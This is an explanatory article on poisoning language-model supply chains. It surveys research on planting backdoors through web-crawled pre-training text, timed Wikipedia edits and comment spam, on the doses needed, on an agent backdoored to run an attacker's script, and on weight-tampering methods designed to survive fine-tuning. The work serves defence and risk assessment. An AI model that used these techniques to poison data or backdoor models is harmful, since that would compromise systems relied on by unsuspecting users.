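# Poisoned data and poisoned weights in the supply chain of language models, and the policy of using pre-trained models without fine-tuning

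## What is the supply chain of a language model, and where can it be poisoned?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training a capable model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing time, so most organisations build their product around a model someone else has trained. The product's supply chain is the outside material it depends on. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) divides this material into software libraries, datasets, models and applications.

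Attackers have slipped malicious code into software supply chains for years. Language models are open to the same attacks, and nobody can read their most important component, the weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reviewer can infer from the contents, from trained artifacts, above all the weights, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. Poisoning means deliberately corrupting the weights, either directly or through the data that shape them. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that writes guidance on software security, ranks supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth in its 2026 risk list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

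### From web text to a released model

The supply chain of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is convenient to trace because the institute published its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (weights saved during training) along with the finished models. Most suppliers of downloadable models publish little besides the final weights.

The supply chain starts with a corpus. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe selecting a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, much of it from web crawls. Site owners decide what goes on their pages, crawler operators decide what to collect, and the supplier decides what to keep. An attacker may therefore need only a page that a crawler will visit, not access to the supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and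 colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, notes that some datasets are lists of web addresses, and that attackers may be able to buy a few of the domains and replace the content. A tampered software package among the supplier's own tools could also silently change the training data, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025).

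Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The model predicts the text of the corpus, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. Olmo 3 went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way, then 100 billion more with an emphasis on code, mathematics and general knowledge, then 50 to 100 billion to improve its handling of long documents. For the larger version, with 32 billion weights, this took about 47 days. The supplier runs the whole stage, so an attacker must be an insider or break in, and could then change the training code, a checkpoint or the proportions of the data mix. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that different teams typically handle successive stages and store the model separately between them, and that careless permissions on this storage could let an insider rewrite the weights.

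Post-training is the supplier's later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. Ettinger and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. From one base model they made several versions, including a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training the whole family used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pre-training total. Post-training data also come from different sources. Suppliers may gather instructions and feedback from large numbers of people, as Vassilev and colleagues note, and any of those people could submit poisoned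 examples.

### From release to product

A supplier can publish the weights on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Or it can keep the weights private and sell access to the model through an interface (API) that takes in text and returns text.

Attackers on a hub can impersonate a supplier by taking over its account or opening a similar-looking one, as OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* describes. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents, lets a user confirm that a download is the file the supplier published, but it doesn't show how the supplier made it. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that training gives slightly different weights each time, so nobody can verify a checkpoint by repeating the stated procedure and comparing hashes.

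Customers who use a model through an interface have no file to check, and the supplier can change the model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a test in which GPT-4 had to tell whether numbers were prime. It got 84% right at first and only 51% three months later, and customers had neither a public changelog nor a way to return to the earlier version. There is no sign of an attack in that case, but a malicious change would reach customers the same way.

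Third parties modify or convert many models before they reach the user. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, merging combines the weights of several models, and conversion tools move weights from one file format to another. *Pramana* (2026), a project that trained models in a classical Indian method of reasoning, is a typical example. The researchers trained some extra weights, merged them into an existing model, uploaded the result to Hugging Face and added compressed copies for ordinary computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "derived model" for a model made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights.

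Anyone who repackages a model can alter its weights, and so can anyone who breaks into a shared conversion service. Users can rely only on provenance, the record of where data or weights came from and who changed them, and this record is often sparse on model hubs. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found large family trees of fine-tuned models. Further down these trees, the documentation tends to be shorter and more often templated or automatically generated.

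Fine-tuning is further training of a released model, by the organisation that uses it or by a third party. It can change the original weights, or it can leave them alone and produce an adapter, a small set of extra weights (usually LoRA) that the software adds to the model. An organisation that fine-tunes a model is exposed to data poisoning, as the original trainer was, because whoever supplies its examples can poison them. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way to poison the training of agents, which are models that act through browsers and other tools. Developers often let a stronger model perform tasks and record its actions as training examples. An attacker who controls some of the pages that model visits can plant examples without access to the dataset. Adapters from third parties can also be malicious. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack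 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that such an adapter changes the model's behaviour without modifying the base weights. A hash check on the base model would therefore still succeed.

Retrieval means fetching documents when the model is used and placing them in its input, without changing its weights. The organisation usually runs the document store, but the documents may come from customers or the open web, and an attacker who can write to these sources can supply false facts or hidden instructions. OWASP's *Development-time threats* counts this as data poisoning, since such documents influence the model's output much as training data do. Vassilev and colleagues tie the term to control over training data. Their narrower usage has a practical advantage, because it separates bad documents, which stop having an effect once they are deleted from the store, from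 bad training examples, whose effect remains in the weights after the examples are deleted.

In deployment, the organisation, or a cloud company on its behalf, runs the model inside a larger program with standing instructions, filters and connections to other tools. Deployment also brings in a lot of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects typical of AI systems, from data handling to serving, and counted 11,508 packages on which they depend. An attacker with access could rewrite the standing instructions, swap the stored weights, or tamper with the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Deployed systems also record requests, answers and user ratings, some of which return to the supplier as training data, so ordinary users have a small influence on the next model.

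### One fault with three possible causes

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to read claim letters and recommend whether to pay. The model works well, except that it recommends payment for every letter that contains the word "marigold".

Perhaps an attacker published web pages on which claim letters containing that word are always approved. An honest supplier's crawler collected the pages, and the model learned the pattern from them. Placing harmful examples in a model's training data is called data poisoning.

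Alternatively, the corpus may have been clean, and the attacker may have downloaded a sound model, changed its weights and put the altered copy on a hub, where the insurer found it. The attacker could have edited the weights directly or trained the model for a while on doctored letters. Altering a model's weights before others use it is called model poisoning.

Alternatively, the attacker left the data and the weights intact and hid a small program in the model's file. Some file formats allow this, including pickle, a Python format that can store instructions as well as numbers. The insurer's computer ran the program when it loaded the model, and the program now checks for the word and overwrites the model's answer. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* treats malicious code in a model's files as a risk beyond data poisoning. Such code is ordinary malware, and the attacker could instead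 use it to steal the insurer's records without changing the model's answers.

The insurer would see the same symptom in each case, but different checks would help. Scanners can search for the hidden program, and a format that holds only data, such as safetensors, has no place for it. Neither measure protects against tampered weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that all such tools address code that runs when a model loads, whereas a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other capability until the right context appears. Comparing the file's hash with the original supplier's would expose the altered copy from the hub, but not the effect of the poisoned web pages, because in that case the supplier's official file carries the fault.

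Whether an attack counts as data poisoning or model poisoning depends on who runs the training. It is data poisoning if an honest party trains the model on data that an attacker doctored, and model poisoning if the attacker runs the training, even when they use doctored data to alter the weights. OWASP draws the line differently. If an attacker poisons a supplier's training data, OWASP treats the resulting model as a case of supply-chain model poisoning from the buyer's point of view. It also counts malware that runs when a model is loaded as model poisoning.

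### Backdoors, triggers and why tests miss them

The insurer's model has a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger here is a word, but it can also be a longer string, an invisible element of a web page or a kind of situation. Some poisoning has no trigger and worsens the model's answers to normal inputs. OWASP classes that as sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect, since the damage shows in everyday use.

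Boisvert and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a model that follows a malicious policy when the input contains the trigger and the normal policy otherwise. They measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and the task success rate, which is the share of tasks it completes correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, because good ordinary performance hides the backdoor.

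If the insurer's testers put "marigold" into 200 letters that should be refused, and the model recommends paying 190 of them, the attack success rate is 95%. The testers also need to know how often the model recommends paying the same letters without the word. If it did so for 185 of them, the backdoor would have little effect, and the problem would mostly be that the model is bad at judging claims.

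Testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger word. Suppose the word appears in one genuine letter in a million and the insurer tests the model on 10,000 letters. The chance that any of them contains the word is about 1%. Even if one did, a single wrong recommendation would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would take for an attack. The insurer would need to test about 690,000 letters for an even chance of including the word at least once. Even a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate can stay hidden if no test contains its trigger. The insurer cannot find the backdoor by reading the model either, because there is no code to review and, as OWASP puts it, the parameters "make no sense to the human eye".

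### What "pre-trained-only" means

Under a pre-trained-only policy, an organisation uses a vetted model as its supplier released it and does not train it further, either by fine-tuning or with an adapter. This prevents poisoning through the organisation's own training. The risk that remains, called residual risk, is that the released model is already poisoned.

The term "pre-trained" is easy to misread because researchers use it in two senses. Often it means the raw model before post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, compares pretrained models, including Olmo 3, with their final post-trained versions. A raw model is good at continuing text but has had little of the training that makes an assistant follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Other researchers use "pre-trained" for almost any model that somebody else trained. Boisvert and colleagues write of "pretrained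 weights" and "base models", but their experiments use Qwen and Llama releases with "Instruct" in their names, which the suppliers had already post-trained. Vassilev and colleagues use the word both for the first stage of training and for finished models from third parties.

In the name of the policy, "pre-trained" means the model as released, including the supplier's post-training. For Olmo 3, that means the Instruct or Think version that the Allen Institute published, not the raw base model, which the institute also offers. "Fine-tuning" here means training after release, so the policy doesn't exclude what suppliers call "supervised fine-tuning" in their own post-training. If a stranger fine-tunes a copy of Olmo and uploads it to a hub, that copy is no longer pre-trained in this sense, even if the organisation that downloads it does no training of its own.

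## How much poisoned text in the pre-training data is enough to plant a backdoor?

An organisation that never fine-tunes still depends on text its supplier collected from strangers. The danger depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs and how much of it gets past the supplier's crawlers and filters. In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The most effective backdoor in an agent that runs commands used about 500,000 poisoned documents, and the same attack failed every time with 250.

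### Getting text into the corpus

For years, researchers who studied poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) checked whether an outsider could do this and found two ways.

One way to poison a dataset published as a list of web addresses was to buy expired domains that still appeared in it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets of captioned images. An attacker needs fewer images than that, since 1,000 poisoned images among 400 million made an image model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time in a local simulation.

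The other way was to edit Wikipedia just before its articles were copied. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but suppliers train on periodic snapshots, not the live site. The snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given one. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot even after an editor removed it from the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower.

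They made no such edits themselves. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method, and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include image hashes. They proposed that Wikipedia randomize the snapshot order or add a delay in which trusted moderators could undo bad edits.

Both methods need a source that the attacker can identify in advance, and such sources make up a small part of a current corpus. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the rest of the web, where an attacker could use a program to post comments on thousands of other people's pages. The paper's method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempt to comment on a random page puts poison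 into the training data. It multiplies three probabilities: that the page takes comments, that the comment survives crawling and text extraction, and that the page then passes the supplier's filters.

To find out how many web pages accept comments, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many suppliers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in saved pages with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor used to make Dolma 3. The extractor kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments.

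Dolma 3's filters removed far more. Simple rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Only 5.5% got through all three. The overall chance is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The filters protect less than one might infer from the 5.5%, because they discard most pages for reasons unrelated to poison. Pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time. An attacker can make up for the discarded pages by posting more. Getting 250 comments into the corpus would take about 190,000 pages chosen at random, but most of those have no comments. An attacker who chose only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

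These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do. Graf and colleagues counted pages that display comments, but in their breakdown by platform, fewer than a quarter of such pages had a form open to people without an account. A site may also block automated posting in ways that don't show in a saved page. The team posted only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone, and studied only one supplier's filters. A comment of 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, is also a small part of most pages, so poisoning 0.13% of a corpus's documents this way changes a much smaller share of its text.

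Advertisements did not provide a way to insert poisoned text, although they also put outsiders' content on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even a crawler that did run the code collected no text written by an advertiser.

Some suppliers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of them, a trigger attached to a harmful question in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better than another in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore ruin most poison that teaches a model to write gibberish but leave many ordinary-looking falsehoods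 in place.

### From percentages to 250 documents

Poison in the corpus helps an attacker only if its effect survives post-training. To test whether it does, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights from scratch. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. Most of the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning.

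The researchers tried four attacks, each on its own set of models. The simplest backdoor made the model write gibberish, and it survived post-training almost intact. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of triggered prompts with gibberish and behaved normally otherwise. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which can contain a company's confidential instructions. It also survived post-training, and in models with more than a billion weights it leaked more text than a handwritten attack did on clean models. The third attack had no trigger, so it affected anyone who asked about its subject. It made models favour one brand over a competitor or state a false fact, and the bias was still measurable after post-training.

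The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, failed. After post-training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, though the trigger still often made them produce incoherent text. Safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, which may be why the backdoor disappeared. Another possible reason, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models had trained on only 5% of the usual amount of data and were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. If so, stronger models might keep the backdoor.

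For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues also reduced the share of poisoned text by factors of ten. The attack still clearly survived at 0.001% of the corpus, or 1 million tokens. But all their models had trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the absolute number of poisoned tokens. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so matching this level would take up to 59 million poisoned tokens if the percentage matters, but only 1 million if the absolute number does.

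Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by varying the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, normally on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

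They measured the backdoor by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack did not work in any of them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on about twenty times more clean text than the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack.

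Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on their share. Each example was somewhat less effective when many were in the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. The number of poisoned examples mattered similarly when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

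The result overturned the idea that a bigger corpus makes poisoned text less effective, but it concerns easy backdoors. To write gibberish, a model only has to break down, and any nonsense will do. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pre-training, and they did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. A small amount of simulated safety training brought the German backdoor's success rate close to zero.

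The AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, wrote in its own account that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that the attacker's main difficulty had always been getting any chosen text into the corpus, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

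### A backdoor in an agent that runs commands

An agent with access to a computer can do more damage than a model that outputs gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text alone could make such an agent run an attacker's command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's site and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the backdoor can do new things long after training ends.

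The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. Each had the Qwen3 design and was pre-trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. All later training used clean data. The models first learned from about 150,000 examples of shell commands, general instructions and safe answers, then went through preference tuning on safety and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The finished agents answered requests with terminal commands.

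Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker must place it in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket. The other was any file path that contains the name of a particular company. Such paths occur naturally in the company's systems, so the attacker need not plant anything after training. This trigger worked nearly as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text as on those that had.

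They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like the chats that Zhang and colleagues had used. Declarations were pieces of ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, which mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the command. A language model wrote the declarations on 10,000 topics in 50 styles.

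To score the agents, Hu and colleagues ran each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. They also reported how often it appeared per attempt. With declarations at 0.1%, the finished agents gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Weights | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
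| Company path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Company path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer to count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works, because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. That is reasonable for an agent with many users. For a single encounter, the per-attempt success rates are the right measure. They are much lower, at about one in two for the company path and one in 55 for the rare string.

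The two measures together also show that the rare string's successes cluster on a minority of requests, while most requests never set off the backdoor. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, about 44% would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, because 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44. The actual figure was 10.5%. An attacker who knew which requests worked could therefore succeed more often than the 1.8% average.

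Success rose with model size for both triggers, but individual runs varied a lot. At 1.7 billion weights, three runs with the company path that differed only in random seed ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the 32-attempt measure. At 4 billion weights, the range was narrower, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

The gap between the triggers is harder to interpret because the test requests also differed. The requests with a company path were all setup jobs. One example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, which is already close to what the attacker wants. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues used unrelated shell tasks and removed any that involved downloading or installing something. An agent is more easily led to run a strange script during a setup job than while listing old files. Clean models never gave the attacker's command on either set of requests, so the poison must have been the cause. But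 the tests of poisoned models without a trigger used only general shell tasks, so it is unclear how often a setup request would set off the backdoor without the company's name.

#### Stating the rule works better than demonstrating it

Demonstrations barely worked. In the 4-billion-weight agents, they reached 3.2% with the company path and 0.0% with the rare string, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for declarations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns a habit of response from a transcript, and that clean chats in post-training can overwrite this habit. They suggest it learns a stated rule as a fact, which training in terminal use does not contradict. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test the mechanism directly.

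Suppliers who rely on filters will have trouble catching this kind of poison. A filter can look for fake chat transcripts scattered through web text, but a poisoned sentence in a technical note looks like any other sentence. Rewriting pages before training may help more, because the backdoor needs the exact trigger and the attacker's exact address, and a paraphrase could lose either one. Graf and colleagues did not test this kind of poison.

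The difference also makes the earlier failed attack less reassuring, because Zhang and colleagues tried to plant their backdoor for harmful requests with imitation chats, which may have been the weaker method.

#### The backdoor mostly appears after supervised fine-tuning

On the 32-attempt measure, the rare string affected only 0.4% of requests in the largest model straight after pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data raised this to 13.1%, preference tuning barely changed it (13.8%), and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly to 10.5%. The company path affected 30.2% of requests after pre-training, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The 30.2% is an average of runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so in at least one run the backdoor was already strong before any post-training.

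The likely reason is that a raw model has not yet learned to answer as an agent. It may have learned the rule about the trigger, but it doesn't reliably respond to requests with commands. Clean fine-tuning teaches it to do so, and the trigger can then affect those commands. A supplier who tested only the raw model could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the finished product, even if the supplier knew the trigger.

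#### Benchmark scores stay the same

The poison did not visibly affect ordinary performance. After pre-training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they got the first word of a shell command right 67.2% of the time and produced the exact reference command 11.5% of the time, against 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. On tasks without the trigger, the post-trained poisoned agents gave the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

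Larger doses of poison do cause measurable harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones that had the same design and training. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law, roughly *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The experiments deliberately used more poison than a backdoor needs, and an unsuspecting supplier will not have a matching clean model for comparison.

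### Documents, tokens and percentages

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. At 0.0005% of the 100-billion-token corpus, the poison was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, or about 200 tokens per document. The main dose of 0.1% is 200 times larger, so it would be about 100 million tokens in 500,000 documents. That matches the 500,000 possible combinations of the 10,000 topics and 50 styles they used to write the declarations.

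With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still set off the backdoor on 1.4% of requests in the largest model after all the post-training. This figure comes from a single run, so the fair comparison is with the matching run at 0.1%, which reached 20.0%, not with the three-run average of 10.5%. The effect is also very small, at about 14 requests out of 1,000 with 32 attempts each, or 0.07% of attempts. An intermediate dose of 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%. More poison surely does not weaken a backdoor, so differences of this size are probably noise. But the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%, so the backdoor had not vanished.

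This seems at first to conflict with the finding that 250 documents are enough. The following table compares the doses. The results from Hu and colleagues are for the 4-billion-weight model and count as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Experiment | Poison | Share of corpus | When tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion weights | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Before post-training | Reliable gibberish |
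| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish, up to 7 billion weights | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | After post-training | Backdoor survived |
| Hu and colleagues, company path | 250 documents, 50,000 tokens | 0.00005% | After post-training | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 2,500 documents, 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | After post-training | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 50,000 documents, 10 million tokens | 0.01% | After post-training | 0.8% |
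| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | 0.1% | After post-training | 20.0% |

Part of the discrepancy comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about eight times as many as the declarations, so 250 of them contain almost as much text as 2,500 declarations.

The rest of the gap comes from what the model had to learn and when the researchers tested it. With roughly half a million tokens of poison, models reliably produced gibberish before post-training, but an agent that had been through full post-training only rarely gave the attacker's command. Reproducing one exact command in response to one trigger is harder to learn than producing gibberish. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one easy behaviour and one document length, and is not a general threshold for poisoning a language model.

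For the company path, the more dangerous trigger, Hu and colleagues tested the largest model with only 250 and 500,000 documents, so the minimum it needs could lie anywhere between the two. The smaller models received 2,500 documents with this trigger, and none of the finished agents gave the command.

It is also uncertain whether the absolute amount of poisoned text matters more than its percentage of the corpus for this kind of backdoor, as it did for gibberish. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare string into three corpora of different sizes. The 0.6-billion-weight model, trained on 15 billion tokens, ended at 0.6%. The 1.7-billion-weight model, trained on 40 billion, reached 20.8%, and the 4-billion-weight model, trained on 100 billion, reached 0.8%. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the corpus explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run,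 and runs vary so much that the differences could be due to chance.

The answer matters to a supplier because, in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the main dose in this experiment would still be about 500,000 poisoned documents if the absolute amount matters, but about 30 million if the percentage does.

Even the lower number looks difficult to reach by the routes that researchers have measured. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 380 million random pages to get 500,000 comments into the corpus, and each comment would carry only about a quarter as much text as a declaration. Wikipedia looks less promising than it used to. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus for an earlier generation of OLMo models through timed edits, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that corpus. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents,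 so the same edits would reach only about 0.004% of all documents.

An attacker could also publish pages on their own sites, where neither moderators nor comment forms limit the amount of text. The HALFLIFE estimate covers only comments, so a supplier cannot use it to determine how much of this text would survive. A determined outsider seems able to plant a few thousand documents, but half a million would require a much larger operation or an insider.

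### What is unknown about the largest models

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The largest model had 13 billion weights in the gibberish tests and 4 billion in the agent tests. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, so they expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable. They say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

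Graf and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way when they trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that praised one brand over a competitor. At a dose of 0.1%, the poison raised the raw models' preference for the brand by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed more of the effect in the larger models, leaving a shift of 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest.

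These models were much smaller than most of those in the agent experiment, and the attack had no trigger. The lack of a trigger may explain why the results disagree. Clean training data contain many ordinary questions and answers that could weaken a general bias, but they are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn its response to it. These results don't show which trend would dominate in a model a hundred times larger. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but saw no clear effect of size in their other attacks.

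Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that could weaken a backdoor. Suppliers train on far more tokens per weight than the roughly 20 in the gibberish experiment. Many also add a stage of higher-quality text near the end of pre-training, as Olmo 3's developers did, but Hu and colleagues left this stage out. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Poison that appears early in training may therefore fade more than poison that appears late, and an outsider has little control over the order.

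It is also unclear how much poisoned text it would take to plant more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command, which an agent's operator could block by restricting which commands the agent may run. They did not test whether poisoning could make a coding agent quietly add a security flaw suited to whatever program it is editing. Such a backdoor would be much harder to notice, and possibly much harder to plant with a few thousand web pages.

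Suppliers are in the best position to find out how much poisoned text is enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that suppliers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain after post-training.

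## How can a trained model be tampered with before it reaches its users?

An attacker who has a copy of the finished weights can choose every training example, test the result and try again, whereas an outsider who plants text on the web has little control over what a supplier's crawlers, filters and training do to it. Anyone can download an open model and alter it this way, but they then have to persuade other people to use the altered copy. To alter a closed model, an attacker would have to work for the supplier or break into its systems.

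### Malicious further training

The most direct method is to train the model further on examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, mixed with normal examples so that the model stays useful. This method predates large language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier, or downloads a finished one, and checks only its accuracy on ordinary images. They trained a traffic-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when the sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored classifier of American signs on Swedish ones, as a customer might, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

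By 2020, many developers were downloading general-purpose language models and fine-tuning them for tasks such as spam filtering. This fine-tuning could overwrite a backdoor. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed how an attacker could prepare for it. Their method minimises

*L*_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇*L*_P(θ)ᵀ ∇*L*_FT(θ)),

where θ stands for the weights, *L*_P is low when the backdoor works, *L*_FT is low when the model does the user's task well, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the user's fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor, and the second term penalises this. Otherwise the second term is zero.

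The attacker may not have the user's data, so Kurita and colleagues also tried similar public datasets as stand-ins. With IMDb film reviews as the stand-in, a backdoor trained without the penalty turned only 14.5% of negative texts positive after the user's fine-tuning, while one trained with the penalty turned 99.8%. The latter model's accuracy on clean text was 92.7%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model, so the user would have noticed nothing. With two other stand-in datasets, the simpler attack reached 100% without the penalty. These models were all small classifiers, a much easier case than an assistant that writes text or runs commands.

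### Editing a stored fact

An attacker can also calculate a change to a few of the weights directly. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. The layer takes a list of numbers *k* that represents a subject, such as the first man on the moon, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*. The resulting list leads the model to the answer "Neil Armstrong". An editing method looks for a small change Δ such that (*W* + Δ)*k* leads to a different name, while the results for other subjects stay almost the same.

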